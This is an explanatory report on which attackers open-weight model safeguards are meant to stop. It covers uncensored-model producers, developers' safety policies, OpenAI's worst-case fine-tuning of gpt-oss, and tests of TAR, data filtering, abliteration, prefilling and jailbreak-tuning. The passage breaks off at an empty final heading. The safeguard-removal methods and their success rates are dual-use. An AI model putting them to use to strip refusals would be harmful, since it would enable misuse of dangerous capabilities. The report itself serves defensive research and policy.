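# Which attackers tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models should be designed to stop

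## How safeguards on open-weight models work and who removes them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are among the best known. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through a website or a programming interface. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year in early 2026.

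Developers usually release open-weight models with safeguards, so that the model declines to help with things like fraud or biological weapons. But anyone who has the weights can modify them, and doing so can remove the safeguards. A safeguard therefore protects only against people who can't remove it or won't take the trouble. People disagree about whether developers should focus on the many attackers with little skill or the few with the means to cause mass casualties.

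### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it produces for a given input. A large language model has billions of them. The developer sets them by training the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights little by little until its predictions improve. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the finished weights gets the trained model for free, but usually without the training data or the code, so "open-weight" describes most downloadable models better than "open source" does.

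Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Most of it is for harmless purposes, such as drafting legal documents, taking medical notes or working in languages that the developer neglected. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models made by ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, a model hub (a website that hosts models for download). This was the largest share for any kind of derivative model, meaning an altered copy of a released one. A developer who made fine-tuning impossible would take away much of what people want these models for.

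Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning in which the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The resulting behaviour is stored in the weights, but it seems to be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. If that is right, the model still has the dangerous knowledge after refusal training, and a modest amount of further training can make it accessible again.

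Abliteration exploits the same weakness without further training. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the space of these activations. Suppressing that direction removes the model's tendency to refuse and leaves its knowledge mostly intact.

External filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Closed models rely on them heavily. With an open-weight model, the user runs the filter and can leave it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still describes filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated users.

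### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

*TamperBench* (2026) defines tampering as any modification of a model's weights or internal representations. A tamper-resistant safeguard is one that a developer builds into the weights, hoping it will survive such changes. Developers take two main approaches.

In tamper-resistant training, developers try to make later harmful fine-tuning fail or take longer. Some methods simulate the attack by tampering with the model during training and then correcting it. Others scramble the internal activity that harmful material triggers, so that the model cannot use it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that outside testers have broken even the best of these methods within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that the methods that last longer tend to damage the model's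 fluency and general knowledge.

Data filtering starts earlier, with the developer leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might bear on biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed every document that contained two or more of the keywords, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, for the last phase of training, a second program checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

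A model trained on filtered data has no separate safeguard to remove, so an attacker has to teach it the missing subject. Filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with defences added after training, but they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. How thoroughly the developer filters also seems to matter a good deal. OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous material on gpt-oss and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with a sibling model whose data had not been cut in the same way, and found that gpt-oss knew about as much biology as would be expected from its general ability.

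With enough fine-tuning on enough data, an attacker can undo any safeguard on an open-weight model, as Casper and colleagues concede. A defender can at best make the work onerous. A safeguard therefore stops only the people who cannot or will not commit the money, skill and time needed to undo it and recover the blocked ability.

### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy, but the copies people had already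 downloaded would have kept working. The UK AI Security Institute points out that stopping downloads is still useful because it slows a model's spread.

Monitoring fails for a similar reason. The developer of a closed model can see incoming requests, check who its customers are and ban those who break the rules, but nobody monitors what a downloaded model does on a private computer. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and anyone who wants to exploit the fault has good reason to keep the old one. A safeguard on an open-weight model therefore stays as it was on the day of release and has to withstand attacks invented later, whereas a closed model's defences can improve as attacks do.

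### Who does the removing

Mostly it is not one kind of person. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, turned up 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately stripped the safety behaviour. At least 1,055 producers had made them, and 61% of those had published just one. A second group, about as large, takes these models and compresses them into formats that run on home computers; only 24% of the producers did that work too. Further down the line are people with no technical background who meet the altered model as a chatbot inside a messaging app. There are businesses as well: Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored one. (The counts come from a single pass by an AI classifier that nobody checked against human judgement, so they are better for proportions than for exact numbers.)

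The skill needed to remove safeguards has been falling. By the same account, removal required a working knowledge of the models' internals until November 2025, when a publicly available tool automated the procedure. The number of new uncensored models then rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The tool accounted for only 54% of new models in early 2026, so it does not explain the whole rise, but it let people who could not have removed safeguards before do so.

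Calling everyone in this chain an attacker would be unfair to many of them and would hide large differences in their resources. From here on, this report uses four attacker tiers, which are a working scheme and not a standard in any field.

| Attacker tier | What the person can do to a safeguard | Rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Nothing directly; runs models that others have altered | An ordinary computer |
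| Hobbyist | Follows published instructions or runs someone else's tool | Up to a few hundred dollars |
| Skilled specialist | Designs a removal where the published methods fail | Up to about $10,000 |
| Well-resourced team | Retrains the model as a research project and adds abilities to it | $1 million or more |

The two upper figures have precedents. The $10,000 comes from a 2024 report on the theft of model weights, in which RAND, an American research organisation, gave a lone professional that budget and a few weeks. Zhang (2026) summarises the report in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. RAND was thinking of hackers who break into companies, so its figure applies only loosely here. The million comes from Wallace and colleagues, who tested gpt-oss against an imagined adversary with machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure and a seven-figure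 computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Some real attackers will fall into the wide gap between the third and fourth tiers. Money is also a crude measure, because a group with little of it but plenty of time may get further than a rich group in a hurry. Zhang's scheme includes time and organisation among its six attributes.

### Two skills that "attacker" runs together

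Two of Zhang's six attributes matter most here because people easily confuse them. One is skill with AI systems, ranging from writing prompts to changing weights directly and beyond. The other is existing knowledge of the field relevant to the harm, such as microbiology or computer intrusion. In this report, "removal skill" means enough skill with AI systems to undo a safeguard, and "harm skill" means knowledge of the relevant field. A person can have removal skill without harm skill, or the reverse.

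Zhang sketches a graduate in microbiology who has become radicalised, works alone in a shared university laboratory and has barely used AI beyond consumer products. This person has a good deal of harm skill and next to no removal skill. The opposite case is a hobbyist who strips the refusals from a chat model, uploads it for others and would not know how to culture a bacterium. (Zhang's other profile, a five-person criminal group after quick money, leans the same way. Its members are good with AI tools and know little about their targets, although on Zhang's scale they stop one rung short of changing weights themselves.)

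The adversary that Wallace and colleagues simulated could both retrain gpt-oss and supply biology data to retrain it on, some of which took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. Other people need little expertise, because they can download a model that someone else has already altered. Altered open-weight image generators, for example, have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

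The distinction matters when choosing a safeguard, because attackers need different skills to defeat different safeguards. An attacker needs only removal skill to get past refusal training. Getting past thorough data filtering by fine-tuning also takes good material on the missing subject and the ability to recognise it as good. That might stop the hobbyist, but it might be little obstacle to the microbiologist, who could give the model the relevant papers to work from. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the need for data is a serious obstacle in practice. A safeguard can withhold uplift, which is the amount the model adds to what a person could do without it, but it cannot reduce the harm skill that person already has.

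Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards and that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. The dispute is over which of these groups safeguards should be designed to stop. A safeguard succeeds under the low-skill standard if it stops people who cannot alter a model themselves, while under the high-resource standard it matters only if it holds against capable attackers who could cause a catastrophe.

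Attackers often rely on someone else to remove a safeguard, which both standards overlook. Once a specialist has altered a model and uploaded the copy, a casual user can simply download it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The number of downloads is not the number of users, and downloads are heavily concentrated in the most popular models, with the tenth most popular alone having more than 2.5 million. But even if users number only a small fraction of downloads, far more people run altered models than make them.

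## Which attackers developers and researchers say they plan for

Many developers state some of their assumptions about attackers in a frontier safety policy, which lists the dangerous abilities a company will test its AI models for and commits it to precautions if it finds them. Twelve leading developers had published one by 21 April 2026. Zhang copied out every phrase in the twelve policies that describes an attacker, separating those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from those about computer attacks.

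### The people named in safety policies

The table shortens Zhang's entries for six of the developers. On weapons, most of the phrases he found concern chemistry and biology.

| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Computer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as one with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking |
| Anthropic | Individuals or small teams with a basic technical background; for novel weapons, well-resourced teams with expert help | Nobody |
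| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill; also well-resourced groups of highly skilled people | Nobody directly; the yardstick is work that takes expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft | People with a general scientific education; also experts with doctorates | Anyone from a low-skilled person to a well-resourced expert |
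| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background; also experts and terrorists | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |

For chemical and biological weapons, all six companies name attackers who are less skilled than experts, and four also name experts. The range is much wider for computer attacks. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI give a reason to consider more skilled attackers in that field. They expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up their operations.

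Among the other six developers, the start-up Magic gives the most exact description of an attacker. For computer attacks, it describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, describes someone with only introductory experience of biology. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI do not describe an attacker for either kind of harm.

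Zhang argues that most of these labels are too loose to test against. If a policy mentions a "well-resourced" attacker but doesn't specify a budget, an evaluator can't know how many attempts to allow the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is similarly loose about novices. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

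Nearly all the descriptions also concern harm skill, and few mention removal skill. G42 is an exception, since it lists fine-tuning among the techniques it considers. Omitting removal skill is reasonable for a closed model, because customers never hold the weights, but for an open-weight model that skill determines whether the safeguard will still be there when someone misuses the model. Researchers who test tamper-resistant training, by contrast, tend to define their attacker by a number of fine-tuning steps, without describing a particular person.

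Zhang remarks that most of the detail in the policies comes from developers of closed models, which makes the omission less surprising. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, Zhang notes, have largely disclosed nothing about the attackers they expect. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still included MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the companies that had promised a safety framework but not published one. Companies may have plans for attackers that they haven't published, but outsiders can't check them.

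The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI describe their policies as of April 2026, and some of the wording may have changed since Zhang's survey. Zhang used version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* had version 3.4 by November 2026. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, though it described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too.

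### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI went beyond naming attackers and simulated one. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, acting as the well-resourced attacker already described, an expert with a seven-figure computing budget. OpenAI did not release the altered copies. The team used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which is probably better than what a real attacker with a million dollars would have. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.

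The researchers easily removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They found that this need not reduce the model's general abilities.

For biology, they also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. The training material included public question sets on hazardous biology and molecular cloning, as well as internal OpenAI material such as a set on tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down) made with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. In early trials, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

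The altered model did well on tests of written knowledge. On long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, every model tested beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached the 80% that experts scored when their most common answer to each question was used.

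The models did worse at troubleshooting. All of them scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, which asks how to fix errors in published protocols. On a second test, which used unpublished procedures that scientists had carried out themselves, none matched a strong expert's 36.4%.

OpenAI chose o3 as its main comparison because it had already judged that o3 fell below High. Wallace and colleagues report that the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on every other biology test. (In the model card, which covers the release version of gpt-oss, o3 leads on tacit knowledge too.) The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but mostly by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. Its clearest lead was on the unpublished procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit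 that ran its own tests, put the altered gpt-oss roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model. OpenAI did not retrain any of the rivals in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's relative strength and the significance of its release.

For hacking, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a piece of software to recover a hidden string of text. The training improved it very little. On professional-level challenges, the gain was within the margin of error and left the model three percentage points behind o3. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network unaided. Gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general mistakes such as mismanaging its time or giving up on a promising approach.

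These results are over a year old, and the reassuring result about hacking is the most outdated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a later model, Astra, may meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. Astra is not an open-weight model, but open-weight models have been trailing closed ones by months.

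Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their biology work to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Hobbyists already remove refusals, and attaching a search tool to a model is ordinary software work, although training the model to use it well is not. So for gpt-oss, the well-resourced team may have gained less over the hobbyist than one would expect from the difference in their budgets. This might not hold for a model with thoroughly filtered training data.

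OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance the hazardous biology capabilities of open-weight models, because on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological risk, and say that their results contributed to the decision to release it. They also warn that if every developer compares its model only with those already available, a series of small steps could carry open-weight models past a dangerous level without any single release appearing to be the cause.

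### Outside reviewers' reservations

OpenAI showed its method to three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and reports that OpenAI adopted nine of those. Some of the recommendations improved the test. OpenAI added exercises in spotting protocol errors after METR asked for practice material closer to ProtocolQA, and it reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because the earlier version had overstated their performance.

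METR's main reservation is about what counts as "High", and it asked OpenAI for clear criteria. By METR's account, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the "below High" rating seemed to depend heavily on that one test. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it sets internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. Another outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that nothing else gave the same signal.

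METR conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. At OpenAI's request, METR cut a reference to an unpublished draft, but it says the cut did not alter its conclusions. OpenAI ruled out suggestions that would take more than 14 working days to carry out, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review is decent evidence that OpenAI attacked its model seriously, but much weaker evidence that gpt-oss fell short of High, since METR never learned where the High threshold lies.

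### Worst-case tests as a condition of release

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want every developer of a frontier open-weight model to run a test like the one OpenAI chose to run. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published the framework in November 2026. Z.AI, which METR lists as Zhipu AI, helped to write it, though the company had not published a safety framework a year earlier.

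Ordinary safety testing, in which evaluators prompt a model and read its answers, can establish only a lower bound on what an altered copy could do. Tse and colleagues therefore call worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They ask developers to measure what an attacker with expertise, money and computing power comparable to the developer's own team could extract from the weights. That attacker is stronger than the one OpenAI simulated, who could not have built gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also want developers to test methods other than fine-tuning, such as merging the model with another or editing its weights directly.

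The results would then determine how the developer could release the model. It could publish the weights in full only if the risk were broadly acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned copies as well as for the original. If the risk fell in a middle range, the developer would restrict access or release the model in stages, and if the risk crossed a red line, it would suspend the release. Models much less capable than the best closed models would need only lighter checks.

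The framework is voluntary, and there is little sign yet of what it will change. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. They say vetted security partners evaluated the model first in controlled settings, and the full weights were released only after safety evaluations were complete. Their account doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that Z.AI has run the test it recommends.

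### How a worry about novices leads to a test by experts

OpenAI's biology threshold is about novices who would use a model, but the company tested gpt-oss by having experts retrain it with a budget that no novice has. The test simulates the person who would alter the model, who need not be the person who uses it.

OpenAI's own justification is that the test gives an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that training on biology data beyond a novice's reach helps them estimate the most that a novice could gain. If the model falls short even after experts retrain it, it should also fall short after anything a weaker attacker does to it. This argument holds even if nobody shares an altered copy, and developers can accept it equally well under the low-skill standard or the high-resource one.

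This approach works only for a model that passes, though. If the altered gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI would have learned very little from the upper bound about novices, who can't do the retraining themselves. The danger to the public would have depended on whether someone able to retrain the model shared the result. A developer in that position needs to judge how altered models spread, and could reasonably refuse to release the weights if it expected even one capable team to publish an altered copy.

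Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI mention that people have already published uncensored versions of many open models, and that dangerous abilities could emerge as a by-product of harmless scientific fine-tuning, but they don't discuss who might use the altered models next. METR notes in a footnote to its review that OpenAI had not asked it to consider attackers with more resources than the simulated one. METR's example of what this left out is a biology start-up that does major retraining on the model and then releases the weights for others to use. The start-up might do this without intending any harm.

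Z.AI's framework with Concordia AI divides attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who don't modify the model to teams with a developer's resources. Tse and colleagues hold that the interaction between the tiers matters more than any one of them, because a professional team can strip the safeguards and release an unsafe copy for ordinary users to download. On this view, testing safeguards against experts helps show what novices may eventually have.

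The same framework also gives a reason for caution about that conclusion. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning those models takes substantial computing power and skill. A novice who finds an altered copy may have nothing to run it on, unless somebody offers it as an online service. Smaller models are much easier to run. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single specialised processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have. Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the larger model because it is more capable, but a casual user could more easily run the smaller one.

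## What it costs to remove today's safeguards

Somebody has to remove a model's safeguards before a casual user can download the altered copy. How many people could do so depends on the money, skill and time it takes. Researchers have tested this for several kinds of safeguard, but they rarely report the results in money. Most count fine-tuning steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Batches and models differ in size, so step counts from different papers are only roughly comparable.

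*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that ordinary refusal training can be removed with "a few steps of fine-tuning". In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Llama models with a training set of only 51 harmful requests and compliant answers. They also tried abliteration, which took less computing power than fine-tuning and did less damage to the models' answers to harmless questions. A public tool now automates the removal of refusals, so a hobbyist can use either method.

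### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set out to show that safeguards could be made much harder to remove, which some researchers at the time thought impossible. In their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, then runs a practice attack of 64 fine-tuning steps on the material to be blocked. The developer measures how much of the blocked ability the attack recovered and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would recover less. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers repeated the attack and adjustment 750 times.

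In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a practice attack, L₁ is low when the attack fails, and E is the average over different attacks. L₂ is low when the model still handles harmless text as it did before. The two λs are the weights the developer gives to each aim.

The choice of L₁ mattered a good deal. An older approach trained the defence to make the attacker's errors as large as possible. This produced enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the model to stay as uncertain as possible about the dangerous material, and it eventually did so throughout the practice attacks.

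They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but limited computing power, and most of their test attacks ran for 500 steps. They excluded anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because that person could train an unprotected model instead. They also excluded attacks that use only prompts.

The main tests used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP. The answers aren't dangerous, but people who know them tend to have dangerous expertise. Guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. The researchers then attacked the TAR model in 26 ways, varying the training data, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and other settings. Its average score rose only to 35.2%, while models defended by four other methods scored between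 61% and 66%. TAR also resisted attacks well on the chemistry and hacking questions.

An average over 26 attacks overstates the protection, though, because a real attacker can try several and keep whichever works best. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR gave uneven protection against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a cheap technique that trains only a small number of weights. This gap matters because a hobbyist on a small budget would probably choose that technique anyway. Some attacks that used learning rates unlike those in the practice attacks also succeeded.

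TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge restricted. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams who found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and left the model writing garbled text. They omitted TAR from their own comparisons because it was expensive and delicate to run.

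### Leaving the dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models far harder than this, fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text related to biological threats. The University of Oxford puts this at up to 25,000 papers. The models learned some of the missing biology but still scored noticeably below an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Models protected by circuit breaking, one of the defences that scramble a model's internal activity, returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of the same fine-tuning.

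Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text with no dangerous biology in it, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. So filtering also protects against accidental removal, which matters because most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in its safeguards.

These scores also come from WMDP, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on its biology section. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The revised test is a fair measure of factual knowledge, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone through laboratory work.

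Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking. None of the defences, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

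The harm from this depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a good search tool could read the papers without any model, so the uplift in such cases is probably limited. That seems right for the small models they trained, but a more capable model might explain a paper to a reader who could not follow it alone.

In an article for EleutherAI, the nonprofit laboratory where some of them work, O'Brien and colleagues say explicitly that they claim only resistance to tampering, not robustness. They don't expect filtering to stop an attacker with unlimited good data, but hope it will be enough against "data-scarce actors". Their own attack used papers that experts had already sorted and labelled. Most hobbyists would have nothing as good, so the test probably understates how well filtering protects against them.

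Filtering doesn't always work, and it seems to have made little difference in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers disclose too little about what they removed for anyone to compare filters properly. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works when it removes a whole scientific field, but seems not to work for narrower topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity.

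There is also reason to doubt that filtering training data secures models trained on DNA. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models anyway and that common techniques can recover it. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that filtering these models' data slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. The excluded sequences are often public, so an attacker can train the model on them.

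### One test for many defences

Developers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight language models against the same nine attacks. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the altered model answered harmful requests.

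Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective, with an average score of 0.84. It fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written in the style of a prompt that tricks the model into complying. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was almost as effective, so an attacker would lose little by using the simpler method.

The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without that condition, some attacks badly damaged the model. When the researchers aimed only for harmfulness, one Qwen model with 8 billion weights fell from 59% to 18% on the test. An unskilled attacker may therefore end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its knowledge. Removing a safeguard without this damage still takes some skill, or a tool built by someone who has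 it.

Five of the 21 models had extra defences, and most of these made no difference against deliberate attacks. TAR was the best of them, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. The researchers then built seven defences and applied each to three models. The only sign of progress they report against deliberate attacks came from TAR, which cut the average score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

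The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps and to training data that was only 2% harmful. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. At full strength, the same kind of attack produced scores of at least 0.82 in every case. Defences like Booster might therefore protect a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but they don't seem to protect against anyone deliberately trying to remove the safeguards.

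*TamperBench* covered only defences that keep a model refusing, so its results say nothing either way about data filtering.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM, a self-destructing safeguard from 2025, are both designed to stop an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that reduces the model's errors on the new examples. SEAM arranges the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers is roughly opposite to the one that improves ordinary answers. Training the model towards harm therefore damages its general ability, but an attacker who does no training doesn't trigger this damage.

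*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two attacks that require no training, abliteration and prefilling. In prefilling, the user writes the opening words of the model's reply, so that the model continues as though it had already agreed. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after abliteration, for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on three standard sets of requests.

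| Set of requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

Kuo and colleagues summarise the change across all the models they tested as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, although TAR started at 29% on HarmBench. Prefilling by itself had little effect on the larger models, but it made a difference to some of the smaller ones. On BeaverTails, abliteration alone succeeded 41% of the time against a SEAM model with 3 billion weights, and abliteration combined with prefilling succeeded 80% of the time.

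These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success. The researchers tried 96 versions of abliteration on each model and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. With a single version chosen in advance, success against SEAM was 84% on AdvBench, 58% on BeaverTails and only 8% on HarmBench. But with five versions it was at least 69% on all three, so an attacker doesn't need many attempts. Another AI model graded the replies by whether they were harmful, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would help a criminal.

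The results for TAR are harder to interpret because Kuo and colleagues report different numbers in different parts of the paper. On BeaverTails, abliteration succeeds against TAR 26% of the time in the main comparison and 83% in a later one. On HarmBench, the figure is 33% in one place and 77% in another. TAR probably makes abliteration harder, but it's unclear from these numbers how much harder.

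*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another 2026 study, supports the same conclusion. It covers three models, including one with a self-destructing safeguard and one whose developers built safety into its original training. Attacks that did not change the weights substantially increased harmful replies.

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning. It works much like TAR, except that the developer abliterates the model during training, then adjusts the original weights so that the abliterated version becomes worse at producing harmful text. On the Llama model, this cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still worked as often as before, about 77% of the time. Combining the method with TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and that of abliteration to 67%. In a smaller model from Google's Gemma family, it cut abliteration's success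 rate from 93% to 49%, and the protected model refused 11% of harmless requests.

A safeguard that limits an attack to a 43% success rate is still not much of a barrier, because the attacker can rephrase the requests that fail or switch to the other attack. Kuo and colleagues conclude that any defence that suppresses harmful answers but leaves the knowledge in place will stay open to simple attacks. If they are right, filtering is more promising, at least for harms that depend on specialised knowledge, though it can't do much about harms that don't.

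### From steps to money

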